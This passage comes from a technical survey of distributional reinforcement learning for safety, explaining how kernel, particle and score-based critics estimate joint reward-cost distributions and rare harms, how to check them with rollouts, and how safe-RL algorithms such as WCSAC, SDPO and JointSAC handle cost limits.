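5. **Fit B.** It minimises the average squared MMD between the two sides over a chosen set of state-action pairs, plus penalties.

One penalty keeps the sum of the coefficients close to 1. Without it, the program could set every coefficient to zero, because both sides of the equation would then be zero.

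The published analyses simplify step 4 by averaging the rewards and the coefficients at the next state separately. This is valid if, given the current state and action, the two are uncorrelated in the sense the formula requires. Otherwise it can have the same flaw as drawing the reward vector and the next state separately. For example, if 10% of steps cause a collision, and all collisions and only collisions leave the robot stuck, separate averaging gives a 1% probability of a collision that leaves it stuck, instead of 10%.

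Mohammadi and colleagues describe a version that keeps each reward with its own next state. Direct computation takes on the order of N²m² operations for each chosen state-action pair at each optimisation step, where N is the number of transitions and m is the number of grid points. With 14,700 transitions and only 100 grid points, that is about 2 trillion operations.

### Why a Matérn kernel

The Matérn kernel depends only on the difference between two points, which simplifies the calculation for shifted grid points. It is also less smooth than the Gaussian kernel. A very smooth kernel gives little weight to fine differences between distributions, so the MMD can be tiny even when the Wasserstein distance is larger. With a Matérn kernel, a small MMD implies a small W₁ distance if the distributions have sufficiently smooth densities and bounded moments.

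This gives a bound on the error of a candidate distribution:

largest W₁ error ≤ constant/(1 − γ) × (largest Bellman residual)^ρ, with ρ = (q − 1)/(d + 2q),

where q > 1 is the order of the bounded moment and d is the number of signals. With q = 4, halving the bound requires a residual about 10 times smaller for two signals, and 64 times smaller for ten.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, claimed a contraction in the Matérn metric. The revised version proves only a weaker form of continuity and derives the uniqueness of the solution from the contraction in Wasserstein distance. Its theorem also excludes distributions with positive probability at a single point, which arise in many safety problems because the cost is exactly zero in most runs. The embedding still exists for these distributions.

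### Recovering probabilities from the embedding

Like the signed weights in categorical learning, the fitted coefficients can be negative, so they are not probabilities. The regression does not constrain their sign. An optional penalty discourages negative values, but only at the state-action pairs used for fitting.

A user can still estimate the average of a smooth function g as Σᵢ ωᵢ(x, a) g(zᵢ) if g belongs to the kernel's function space. The probability that cost exceeds a threshold is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and that function is not in the space. A user can replace the jump with a smooth ramp, but this gives a blurred probability that assigns partial weight to costs just below the threshold.

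Recovering the exact probability is ill-posed, meaning that very small errors in the embedding can cause large errors in the probability. For example, suppose the cost is exactly 10 in one distribution, and either 9.5 or 10.5 with equal probability in another. With the kernel above, the MMD between them is only 0.02, but the probability of a cost above 10 is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Moving about 1.4% of the first distribution's probability to a very distant point would give the same MMD.

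KE-DRL therefore adds a recovery step after fitting. This step computes non-negative weights that sum to 1 and approximately reproduce the embedding, with penalties that pull the weights towards a reference distribution. The reference distribution is the positive coefficients, rescaled to sum to 1. The penalties stabilise the weights, but they can largely determine the estimated probability of harm where the embedding contains little information about the tail.

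### What the error bounds leave out

Mohammadi and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound for an embedding estimated from n pairs of a state-action input and an observed return or Bellman target. In the best case their analysis allows, the error shrinks as n^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data.

In off-policy evaluation, the log does not contain returns from π, so KE-DRL fits B to the Bellman equation instead. The revised paper states that its bounds do not show that this estimator is consistent. A complete bound would have to combine the errors from the finite grid, the estimated policy ratios, the random features that sometimes approximate the kernel, the numerical optimisation and the recovery step.

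The bound on W₁ error does not fill this gap, because it applies to probability distributions and uses the maximum of the exact residual over all states and actions. The program uses signed coefficients and averages an estimated residual over selected points. Checking the residual on held-out inputs helps detect overfitting, but the check reuses the policy ratios and other quantities estimated from the training data, so it can miss errors in them.

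### Simulations and hotel searches

Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a system with five state variables, one action variable and three rewards. They used three kinds of policy (Gaussian, uniform and logistic) and tested all six combinations of behaviour and target policy. For each combination, they generated 100 datasets of 300 trajectories, each with 50 time points. They compared the estimated embeddings at ten random state-action pairs with embeddings from 10,000 simulated trajectories of the target policy.

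The average root-mean-square error of the embedding values was between 0.026 and 0.030 for all six combinations, so the method worked about equally well across these changes of policy. However, these errors are in the height of a function and do not measure how accurate the recovered probabilities would be. In the example with policies A and B, the embeddings differed by only 0.048 at the harmful success, though errors under different kernels are not directly comparable. The simulated rewards were also independent of the next state given the current state and action, so the simplification in step 4 was valid by design.

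The real-data application uses hotel searches from the travel site Expedia. Each destination is a trajectory and each search is a time step. The action summarises the displayed list of hotels by average price, number of promotions and spread of prices. The two rewards are gross revenue per night and total clicks. Mohammadi and colleagues used 10,000 transitions for training and 4,000 for testing, and compared a policy designed for revenue with one designed for clicks.

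The revenue policy favoured higher and more varied prices, while the click policy favoured lower prices and more promotions. Their held-out Bellman residuals were similar, at 0.0513 and 0.0478. The two policies' recovered revenue distributions overlapped substantially. In the recovered click distributions, the click policy had a higher mean return and a higher probability of a return of at least one or at least two, but the probabilities of at least three differed little.

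No one ran either policy, so these estimates cannot be compared with observed returns. Mohammadi and colleagues do not interpret the differences as causal, because Expedia did not assign the displays at random. They checked that each action variable stayed within its observed range, but this does not establish overlap for combinations of variables. For example, a log can contain lists with high prices and lists with many promotions but no list with both.

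## Estimating rare harms and checking the estimate

A particle critic can match almost all of a joint return distribution and still miss a rare harm, because M equal-weight particles can only represent probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. With M = 128, each particle has a weight of about 0.0078, so a harm with a true probability of 0.002 gets an estimate of either 0 or at least 0.0078, regardless of the training loss.

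### Harms rarer than one particle

Haußmann and Kandemir show that if a harm's probability p is below 1/(2M), half the weight of a particle, the estimated probability is always off by at least p, a relative error of 100% or more.

This matters for a user who allows an action only if its probability of harm is at most some cap. With p = 0.002 and M = 128, there are two cases:

- If no particle lies in the harmful region, the estimate is 0, and the user wrongly allows the action under every cap below 0.002.
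- If at least one particle lies there, the estimate is at least 0.0078, and the user wrongly rejects the action under every cap from 0.002 up to 0.0078.

CVaR has a similar problem. Suppose the loss is 100 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise. The true CVaR is 100 for the worst 0.2% of cases and 25.6 for the worst 1/128. With 128 particles, the estimate is the same for both fractions because the particle with the largest loss fills the tail in each case. Placing that particle at 62.8 minimizes the larger error, but both estimates are then wrong by 37.2. In general, for a loss of size t with probability p and M particles, at least one of the two errors is at least (t/2)(1 − 2pM), which is 24.4 here.

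Better training does not help in this example, because even the particles with the smallest possible error miss the loss of 100. Minimizing W₁ error puts every particle at a loss of 0, and minimizing W₂ error puts one at 25.6 and the rest at 0. Bootstrapping then passes the omission on to earlier states, whose targets consist of these particles.

The limit applies to any single set of particles, but an average over many updates can be more accurate. If each update rounds the particle count at random and without bias, a harm with probability 0.002 gets one of the 128 particles in about a quarter of the updates and none in the rest, so the average is correct. This requires an algorithm that keeps replacing its particles, because particles that only move by small gradient steps can get stuck at the wrong count.

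### Learning the score instead

SVDRL, the method that Haußmann and Kandemir propose, avoids the limit by learning a continuous distribution from which a program can draw as many samples as it needs. It learns the score, the gradient of the log-density. Since a distribution on a few exact values has no density, the method first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the return vector. The score of the noisy distribution at a point z is

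s_σ(z) = (E[Z | Z + σε = z] − z) / σ²,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The score points from z towards the average of the clean returns that could have produced z. If the return is always 10 and σ = 2, for example, the score at 14 is (10 − 14)/4 = −1.

To fit the score, the learner adds noise σε to an ordinary bootstrapped target r + γz′ and trains the network to predict −ε/σ from the noisy value. The prediction with the lowest average error is exactly the score. The gradient is correct on average even when each target uses only one observed successor, which is not true of many particle losses.

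The score has to be learned at more than one noise level. In the earlier example of a loss of 100, written as a return of −100, the score at −99 is −1 when σ = 1, whether the harm has a probability of 0.002 or 0.02, because taking the gradient of the logarithm removes any constant factor in the density. At σ = 100 the two outcomes overlap, and the score at −50 is 0.00498 if the probability is 0.002 and 0.00480 if it is 0.02. Only high noise levels give information about how likely the harm is, and even there the difference is small. In one test, networks trained only at the lowest noise level assigned 32% of the probability to the wrong one of two groups of outcomes, compared with about 6% for networks trained at many levels.

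The Bellman equation links the noise levels. Multiplying a return by γ also multiplies its noise by γ, so noise of size σ at the present state corresponds to noise of size σ/γ at the next. With a single possible successor x′,

score at x, level σ, point y = (1/γ) × [score at x′, level σ/γ, point (y − r)/γ].

Suppose the return from x′ is always 10, r = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the return from x is also 10. At σ = 0.9 and y = 10.9, the left side is −0.9/0.81 = −1.11. On the right side, the noise level is 1 and the point is 11, so the score is −1. Dividing by 0.9 gives −1.11 again. With several possible successors, the right side becomes an average, weighted by how likely each successor is to have produced y. SVDRL adds a second training loss that penalises violations of this equation.

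To draw a return vector, the program starts with a point of pure noise. It lowers the noise level step by step, each time moving the point along the score and adding a little noise. In most of the small test problems this takes 512 steps, so 4,096 draws require about 2.1 million network evaluations. If the learned score is right, a harm with probability 0.002 should appear about 200 times in 100,000 draws.

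SVDRL also keeps M particles, which it moves along the score while pushing them apart. They make choosing actions fast but have the same resolution limit as any other particles.

### A valid but loose error bound

Haußmann and Kandemir prove a bound on the sampler's error for a fixed policy and bounded returns. The bound covers distributions with several separate clusters, which many results on this kind of sampling exclude. The bound on total variation distance includes the mismatch between the starting noise and the true noisy distribution, the score errors added up over all noise levels, and the error from taking finitely many steps. The Wasserstein bound also includes the smoothing from the last bit of noise, and repeated bootstrapping multiplies the error by at most 1/(1 − γ).

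The total variation bound held in all 80 cases checked, but it was 4.4 to 34 times the measured error. For the simplest test problem, the bound was 0.38 and the measured error was 0.046. At least two thirds of the total variation bound came from the finite number of steps. The Wasserstein bound was looser, with a median of 177 times the measured error.

Neither figure is much use for judging the estimated probability of a harm whose true probability is 0.005, because with a total variation error of 0.046 the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.051. The theorem shows what the error depends on, but checking whether the estimated probability of a rare harm is accurate requires a direct test.

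### Results on the rare-event chain

The main test is a small problem with two signals and γ = 0.95. A risky action usually returns about (60, 20), but with probability p it returns about (−80, 40). A safe action returns about (50, 30). Within each of these groups, each component varies by about 0.64. The researchers tested six versions, using p = 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01 and putting the branching point either directly after the action or two steps later. For each version, they asked ten questions about the rare event, such as its probability, the CVaR down to the worst 0.1%, and whether the risky action meets a cap on harm. Two more questions concerned the rest of the distribution.

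With 128 particles each, SVDRL had a lower error than the best of six particle critics in all 60 rare-event comparisons and all 12 others. In a second set of training runs, its error on rare events was lower by a median factor of 5. Against critics with 512 particles, which need a comparable amount of computation, it had a lower error in 40 of the 60 rare-event comparisons and 10 of the other 12. These counts are based on average error, whether or not the difference was statistically significant.

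These are the results for p = 0.005 with the branching point two steps later:

| Question | SVDRL | Best particle critic, M = 128 | Sliced W₂, M = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in 0.1% CVaR of the first signal | 6.9 | 67 | 0.30 |
| Error in the log of the harm probability | 0.16 | 4.8 | 0.26 |
| Correct decisions under a cap on harm | 100% | 71% | 96% |

A log error of 0.16 means that the estimated probability was typically off by a factor of about 1.17. The 4.8 is harder to interpret, because the researchers replaced estimates of zero with one in a million, which gives a log error of 8.5, while an estimate of one harmful particle out of 128 gives 0.45. A critic that had no harmful particles slightly more than half the time, and one the rest of the time, would average about 4.8.

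With 2,048 particles, about ten should represent the harm. That was enough to locate it far more accurately than SVDRL did, and the researchers suggest using about 10/p particles as a rule of thumb, where p is the probability of the harm. SVDRL greatly overestimates the width of the rare group of outcomes. The same happened when they trained the score network directly on samples from the true distribution, without bootstrapping. The estimated width was 13 to 15 times the true value, and the estimated harm probability was 0.007 to 0.011 instead of 0.005. When a network is trained on few examples of an outcome, it has little data for estimating the shape of the density around it.

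### Where particles do as well or better

The sampler works poorly when returns take only a few exact values, because the score becomes very steep at low noise levels. For two equally likely values that differ by 1, the score's slope reaches 2,400 at σ = 0.1 and 39,600 at σ = 0.05. A network cannot fit such slopes well, and the sampling steps overshoot.

Resource gathering is a task of this kind. An agent collects treasure on a 5 × 5 grid, where an attack may kill it. With an attack probability of 0.1 and a cap on the probability of death, SVDRL's sampler led to the wrong decision in 80% of cases. SVDRL's own 128 particles estimated the death probability better than any other critic, with a typical error of about 3%, against about 20% for the best competitor. At an attack probability of 0.02, the errors were about 16% for the particles and 57% for the best competitor. The particles did well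 because their targets represent each successor in proportion to its known probability. At 0.005, the resolution limit was again a problem. The average estimate over many evaluations was 0.0053, close to the true 0.005, but 48% of the decisions from single evaluations were wrong.

SVDRL has a rule for choosing between its particles and its sampler without knowing the true distribution. It reports the particles if they form clusters that are far apart relative to their width, or if several particles form a cluster narrower than the smallest noise level. The rule worked well on this task, but Haußmann and Kandemir added the second condition after seeing the problem on the same task, so the result is not an independent test of the rule. Without that condition, 80% of the decisions would have been wrong at an attack probability of 0.02.

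They also compared the methods on eight synthetic processes whose return distributions are known mixtures of Gaussians. SVDRL described the shape within each group of outcomes best on all eight, and on seven when the other methods could use its target sets. It was not the best at estimating the groups' probabilities, where 1/M limited every method. On the four processes with a single group per action, SVDRL's advantage came from using 4,096 draws while the other methods used 64 to 192 particles. With 4,096 particles, other methods did better than SVDRL on all four.

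One of these four processes includes the earlier pair of actions, which differ only in the sign of the covariance between their rewards. SVDRL's squared W₂ error on this process was 0.038. The best competitor's error was 0.205 with 128 particles and 0.017 with 4,096. The squared W₂ distance between the two actions' return distributions is about 11.6, so all of these critics are accurate enough to tell the actions apart.

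Results on the ten-signal chain of Debes and Tuytelaars divide the same way. On the original chain, where returns take exact values, their particle methods were more accurate. After Haußmann and Kandemir added enough random noise to the rewards, SVDRL's sampler beat critics with 128 particles. Critics with 4,096 particles still had shape errors 1.6 to 3 times lower than the sampler's. In the maze tests with image observations, SVDRL came third of four methods in every version.

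The score model's advantage is therefore narrower than it appears from the "60 of 60" figure. It is largest when returns vary continuously and using about 10/p particles is impractical.

### A checking procedure

A user can check any critic, whatever its representation, by running the policy and comparing the results with the estimate:

1. Freeze the policy, and choose the starting states and the definition of harm in advance.
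2. Run fresh, independent rollouts that played no part in training. Record the reward and cost of the same run together.
3. Compute return vectors with the critic's discount factor. Compute undiscounted totals as well if the safety limit uses them.
4. Compare the whole distribution with the critic's, using the Wasserstein or energy distance.
5. Check the frequency of harm, the cost in harmful runs, and the correlation between reward and cost separately.

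For simulated robots, Haußmann and Kandemir froze each policy and ran 1,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps from each of 64 starting states. With γ = 0.99, stopping there leaves out at most 0.004% of the largest possible return. This test needs a simulator that can restart from exactly the same state.

The distance in step 4 needs a reference value, because even two samples from the same distribution differ. On the ten-signal chain, two samples of 128 random draws from the true distribution had a W₂ distance of 0.54. Several trained critics had a lower distance, about 0.45, because their particles were more evenly spread than random draws. A useful reference is the distance between two separate batches of rollouts of the same size.

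A small overall distance doesn't show that the critic has found a rare harm. Suppose again that the true loss is 100 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise, and that the critic predicts 0 every time. The distances are:

- W₁ = 0.002 × 100 = 0.2
- W₂ = √(0.002 × 100²) ≈ 4.5
- squared energy distance = 2 × 0.002² × 100 = 0.0008

The energy distance is the same for an estimate that misses the harm completely as for one that shifts a fixed return by 0.0004. W₂ is far more sensitive to a missed harm, but it also reacts strongly to small rounding errors in the probability of distant outcomes, and this can hide differences in shape. Step 5 therefore needs separate checks.

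The correlation between two returns can depend almost entirely on the harmful runs. In the rare-event chain with p = 0.005 and no delay, the returns are uncorrelated among harmful runs and among harmless runs, but harm lowers the first return by 140 and raises the second by 20, so the overall correlation is −0.91. A batch of 200 rollouts contains no harm 37% of the time, and the correlation estimated from it is then close to zero. It helps to report the correlation for all runs and for harmless runs alone, along with the number of harmful runs.

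### How many rollouts

If harm has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on the probability:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation 3/n works because ln 20 is very close to 3. *REIN* (2026) uses the exact formula to set an upper limit on the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, given that all its attempts have failed. The exact limit is 4.57% after 64 failed attempts, compared with 4.69% from 3/n, and 31.23% after eight, compared with 37.5%.

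Measuring a probability takes many more runs than ruling one out. The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a standard error of 10% of p requires

n = 100(1 − p)/p.

| Harm probability p | Harmless runs needed for a 95% limit of p | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.005 | 598 | 19,900 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 | 49,900 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,900 |

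The last column agrees with the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ takes about 10^(r+2) samples. In every row, the expected number of harmful runs is about 100. A standard error of 10% gives a 95% interval of about ±20%. Narrowing that interval to ±10% at p = 0.005 would take about 76,000 rollouts.

Any estimate about the harmful runs alone uses only these 100 runs. If their costs have a standard deviation of 10, the estimated mean cost given harm has a standard error of 1. With 19,900 rollouts, an estimate of the 0.1% CVaR uses only about 20 tail cases.

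When k runs are harmful, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson limit, the value of p at which k or fewer harmful runs would have a 5% probability. One harmful run in 1,000 gives a limit of about 0.0047. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing reinforcement learning policies under noise, certifies a policy only if this limit is below the acceptable failure rate. The confidence level is chosen separately from that rate. It describes the reliability of the test, so "95% confidence" does not mean that 95% of runs are safe.

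*Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) states the same guarantee for one fixed policy and independent rollouts. If a user tests 20 policies and keeps one that caused no harm, the ordinary limit of 3/n is too low. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 corrects for this and raises the limit to 6/n.

When a harm is very rare, observing none in a sample gives almost no information about its actual probability. In *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026), the true failure probability was about 0.000015, and 29 of 30 simulations, each with 4,000 samples, contained no failures. The upper limit from such a simulation is 0.00075, which is valid but 50 times the true probability.

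Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results to correct for this. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) develops the method for problems with many variables. Suppose the floor is wet in 1% of runs, half of those runs end in an accident, and dry floors are always safe. A user who simulates only wet floors and multiplies the accident rate by 0.01 needs about 100 runs for a 10% standard error, instead of 19,900. But if accidents can also happen on dry floors, simulating only wet floors will miss them, so the simulated conditions must include every way harm can arise.

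### Signs that a critic has failed

**Collapsed particles.** If many particles share almost the same position, the critic may no longer capture the variation in returns. When Haußmann and Kandemir removed the repulsion between SVDRL's particles, only 3.5% of them remained distinct on the process with opposite correlations, and the shape error grew 204-fold. However, particles should coincide when the true returns take only a few exact values, as in resource gathering. The returns from the rollouts show whether this is the case.

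Biased gradients can make a critic's predicted spread collapse, but the spread can also be far too large, even when the mean looks accurate. On the simulated Hopper robot, a quantile critic's mean error averaged only 2 return units over training runs, but its standard deviation was about 11 times that of the rollouts. Its central 80% interval contained only 24% of the observed returns, but contained all of them after the error in the mean was removed. The average error was therefore small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so a user should check the mean, the standard deviation and the interval coverage of each trained critic.

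A negative estimate for the probability of harm means that the final projection of the signed categorical weights onto a true distribution was skipped. If that projection changes the estimate a lot, the result depends more on the projection than on the data.

**Unstable or conflicting estimates.** A harm probability that keeps switching between 0 and 1/M has reached the resolution limit. With SVDRL, the distance between the particles and the sampler's draws is another warning sign, and measuring it requires no rollouts. This distance matched the particles' true error to within 12% when returns formed a single group, but with several groups it could be larger than both the particles' error and the sampler's error.

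### Chance outcomes and too little data

A return distribution describes how outcomes vary when the same policy runs many times. The learner's uncertainty about that distribution is separate, and more data reduces it without changing how the outcomes vary. A policy that causes harm in one run out of 200 will keep doing so however well the learner knows the rate.

Drawing more samples from a learned model makes the estimate of the model's harm rate more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. If 500 of 100,000 draws are harmful, the 95% interval from the draws is 0.46% to 0.54%. But if the training data contained only 200 visits to the dangerous state, one of which ended in harm, the data alone are compatible with a harm rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

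The tests on the rare-event chain show how well each critic can store a known rare harm and pass it back to earlier states. They do not address this uncertainty, because the learner built its targets from the known transition probabilities. A learner with only a log of transitions could learn about the harm only if the log contained it. If the harm has a probability of 0.005 on each visit to a state, a log of 200 visits has a 37% chance of not containing it.

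To estimate the uncertainty due to limited data, the user can resample the training trajectories, train a critic on each resampled set and compare the estimated harm probabilities. Some of the differences will come from random initialisation, and the user can measure how much by training several critics on the same data. If the log contains no harm, every resampled set will also contain none, and the critics may all estimate a probability of zero. The number of relevant visits then gives a better upper limit on the probability. For example, 200 harmless visits rule out only probabilities above about 1.5%.

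## Choosing actions and policies with the joint distribution

A user can rank trained policies by their joint return distributions, a learning algorithm can use the joint distribution to enforce a limit during training, and an agent can use it to compare actions at every step.

Ranking policies is the simplest use of the joint distribution. Each policy stays fixed, so the results on policy evaluation apply, and the user only has to compute a criterion from each distribution. Policies A and B from the earlier example have the same marginals, but B has the better 10% CVaR of net return, while A has the higher probability of success without harm. Enforcing a limit during learning is harder, because every policy update makes the critic's estimate slightly out of date. Choosing actions step by step adds another difficulty, because the distribution at each state depends on the actions the agent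 will choose later.

### Choosing each action by its mean

MD3QN, the particle method of Zhang and colleagues, bootstraps from the joint distribution of whichever next action has the highest expected total,

Q(x, a) = E[Z₁ + … + Z_d].

Zhang and colleagues prove that one exact update of this kind shrinks the largest difference between two estimates of Q by a factor of γ. Repeated updates therefore bring Q to the highest achievable expected total. The proof works because taking the expected total of both sides gives the ordinary single-reward update.

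This does not establish that the joint distribution converges. Suppose one action at state x′ has the outcomes of policy A and another has those of policy B, and both have an expected net return (reward minus cost) of 7. If state x always leads to x′ with no immediate reward or cost, and γ = 0.9, the expected net return at x is 6.3 whichever action the agent takes at x′. But the 10% CVaR of net return at x is −18 with A's action and −9 with B's. If small errors keep changing which action looks better, the expected net return at x converges to 6.3, but the joint distribution keeps switching between the one for A's action and the one for B's.

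Ties between the best actions can keep the joint distribution from converging. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every state has a single best action, the agent's choices stop changing once the errors in Q are small enough. After that, the updates are the same as for a fixed policy, so the joint distribution converges too. Neither argument covers neural networks or an agent that chooses by tail risk instead of the mean.

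### Why a tail-risk plan can contradict itself

A cautious agent could recompute the CVaR of its remaining cost at every state and take the action with the lowest CVaR. Even with exact distributions, these actions can differ from the plan that minimizes CVaR at the start.

Suppose a robot reaches its goal at no cost in 90% of runs. In the other 10% it finds the corridor blocked. It can then take a detour, which always costs 5, or squeeze past the obstacle, which costs nothing with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. Without discounting, the 10% CVaRs of cost are:

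| Plan for a blocked corridor | Calculated at the start | Calculated at the blockage |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 5 | 5 |
| Squeeze past | 2 | 20 |

At the start, the worst 10% of runs are the ones with a blockage, so the CVaR averages over everything that can happen there. Squeezing past has a CVaR of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the robot plans to do that. Once it reaches the blockage, the worst 10% of its possible futures are the collisions alone. Squeezing past now has a CVaR of 20, so the robot takes the detour. The policy it follows has a CVaR of 5 from the start, although squeezing past would have given 2.

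Expected cost doesn't cause this conflict, because the expected cost at the start is an average of the expected costs at later states. CVaR at a fixed level is not generally an average of the later CVaRs at that level. In this example, the worst 10% of cases at the start are all of the cases at the blockage.

The problem extends beyond CVaR. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* that a non-linear utility invalidates the usual Bellman equation. The utility of a run generally can't be split into a utility for past returns plus a utility for future returns. For example, an agent that needs a total reward of at least 10 should take different risks when it has collected 9 than when it has collected 2.

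One solution is to commit to the plan made at the start. Another is to include the rewards and costs so far in the state. For CVaR, this second approach uses the identity

CVaR_α(C) = min over b of { b + E[max(C − b, 0)]/α },

where C is the total cost of the run. For a fixed threshold b, the agent minimises the expected amount by which the total exceeds b. This is an ordinary expectation, so the plan stays consistent as long as the state records the cost so far. In the example the best threshold is b = 0, and the robot prefers to squeeze past both at the start and at the blockage. The agent still has to search for b, and a criterion that involves several signals may need a running total for each of them.

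### How safe-learning algorithms treat reward and cost

Safe-learning algorithms rarely model how reward and cost vary together. They use a separate critic for each and usually combine the critics' estimates only in the objective that trains the policy.

Yang and colleagues introduced an early distributional example, WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), in 2021. *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that WCSAC takes an algorithm with critics for expected reward and expected cost, and replaces only the cost critic with a distributional one. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, summarises the policy's objective as maximising expected reward minus a multiple of the CVaR of cost, plus a bonus for varied actions.

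The original cost critic learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the cost as Gaussian, which gives

CVaR_α ≈ μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For α = 10% this is μ + 1.755σ. Policies A and B both have a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 6, so the formula gives 12.5, while the true CVaR is 20. It can also err in the other direction. A cost of 100 with a probability of 1% has a 10% CVaR of 10, but the formula gives about 18.5.

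A later version of WCSAC, from 2023, learns quantiles instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* points out that the algorithm still sets its penalty from the critic's estimate of risk, so the penalty is too small when the critic underestimates the tail early in training.

Tetteh and Fleming retested the Gaussian version on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a fixed penalty weight and a limit of 25 on the 10% CVaR of episode cost. It met the limit in all three training runs on the half-cheetah and the ant, but not on the hopper and the walker. OQ-SAC, the method they compared it with, also met the limit in every run on the hopper and in four of five runs on the walker, where the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3.

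SDPO, the algorithm of Zhang and Weng, uses distributional critics that learn quantiles for the reward and separate quantiles for each cost, so it models the marginal distributions but not the joint distribution. To enforce a limit b on a risk measure ρ, it adds ln(b − ρ)/η to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as ρ approaches b, which keeps the policy away from the limit. The initial policy must satisfy the constraints, but one that stands still often does. If the algorithm could solve each problem exactly and the solution met certain conditions, the barrier would lower the objective by at most 1/η per constraint.

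In problems with 1,000 randomly connected states, SDPO reached the required level of 51 for the 10% CVaR of reward faster than a multiplier method. In a robot navigation task with a limit of 25 on expected cost, it stayed within the limit during training, while CPO did not. SDPO also learned faster or earned more reward than IPO, the algorithm it extends, which uses only means. These results support learning distributions but provide little evidence about tail cost, because the main tests applied CVaR limits to the reward and limited the separate costs only by their expected values or by the probability of entering a hazard.

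Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, also learn two marginals, each as a categorical distribution, but the policy's objective uses only their means. To limit cost, their algorithm, CDMPO, samples several candidate actions during exploration and executes the one with the lowest expected cost. It also adds a training loss that raises the estimated cost of the policy's other actions relative to these cautious ones. On two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, CDMPO had the highest return of the six algorithms tested and broke the limit less often during training. WCSAC was about as safe but had a much lower return.

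**Task costs and violation costs.** *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) learns quantiles of the task cost, which measures progress towards a goal. It estimates the distribution of safety-violation costs separately, by smoothing a batch of stored costs, and adds a penalty on their CVaR to the quantile loss. This method therefore also doesn't represent the joint distribution of the two costs.

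In 100 test episodes, their robot reached 448 goals, compared with 329 for a version that penalised the mean violation cost and 239 for one without a penalty. The mean violation costs were similar, at 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. The robot therefore performed the task better at about the same level of safety. It is also unclear why the penalty would help. In the published formula, it depends on stored costs and not on the network's parameters, so it has no gradient to update the network.

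**Expected values with a probabilistic guarantee.** *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) presents PLS, a method that starts with a policy trained on logged data. The policy takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs and imitates logged behaviour that achieved similar totals. The totals it achieves can be far from the targets, so PLS tries different pairs of targets. It uses one Gaussian process to predict the expected reward for each pair and another to predict the expected cost. Gaussian processes are statistical models that give both a prediction and its uncertainty.

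Wachi and colleagues deliberately ignore correlations between the two processes. Including these correlations would not produce a joint return distribution, because they describe how errors in the two expected values vary together across targets, not how reward and cost are paired in individual runs. The safety guarantee also concerns expected cost, which stays within the limit with high probability for every pair of targets that PLS tries, provided the models' assumptions hold and the search starts from a safe pair.

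Of the seven methods tested, PLS was the only one whose mean cost stayed within the limit of 20 on all nine tasks. On a task where an ant-shaped robot moves in a circle, the same kind of policy without the search had a cost 2.23 times the limit. PLS lowered the cost to 0.77 times the limit, and the normalised reward fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

### JointSAC: one combined value

JointSAC, from October 2026, has a name that suggests a joint distribution, but it learns no return distribution at all. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine task performance and safety into a single expected value:

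Q = (1 − γ) min{r, g} + γ min{r + E[V(next state)], S}.

Here r is the reward, g is a safety margin that is negative in a failure state, and V is the value of the next state under the best action and the worst disturbance. The safety value S, which the program learns at the same time, is roughly the smallest margin expected under the current policy.

When γ is close to 1, Q is approximately the smaller of the task value and the safety value. An action with a task value of 10 and a safety value of −2 scores −2, while one with a task value of 6 and a safety value of 8 scores 6, so the agent prefers the second. The safety value can also lower the score of a safe action. For example, an action with a task value of 10 and a safety value of 8 scores 8. To avoid this, the program multiplies all safety margins by a large factor K.

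For small problems with a table of values, Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the best task performance among policies that always stay safe. The proof requires a large enough K, a learner that ends up close enough to a safe solution, and several other assumptions. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a smallest safety value of 0.1 before scaling, K = 1,010 is large enough for the proof. They acknowledge that such large factors can make training numerically unstable, and that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks.

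For rare harms, the theorem's most important assumption is that every action that could leave the safe set under some disturbance has a negative safety value. But S averages over random next states. If an action leads to a safety value of 10 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01, the average is 9.8, so the action looks safe and the theorem does not cover it.

Rao and colleagues tested JointSAC and other methods on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbs the robot, with five training runs per task and 300 test episodes per run. JointSAC's highest mean cost on any task was 0.03, on a hopper task where it also earned a reward of 3,267, more than twice that of any other method. One multiplier method's mean cost reached 153 on a half-cheetah task. JointSAC did not always earn the highest reward. On a walker task, it earned 2,870 at a cost of 0.00, while the same multiplier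 method earned 3,963 at a cost of 0.25.

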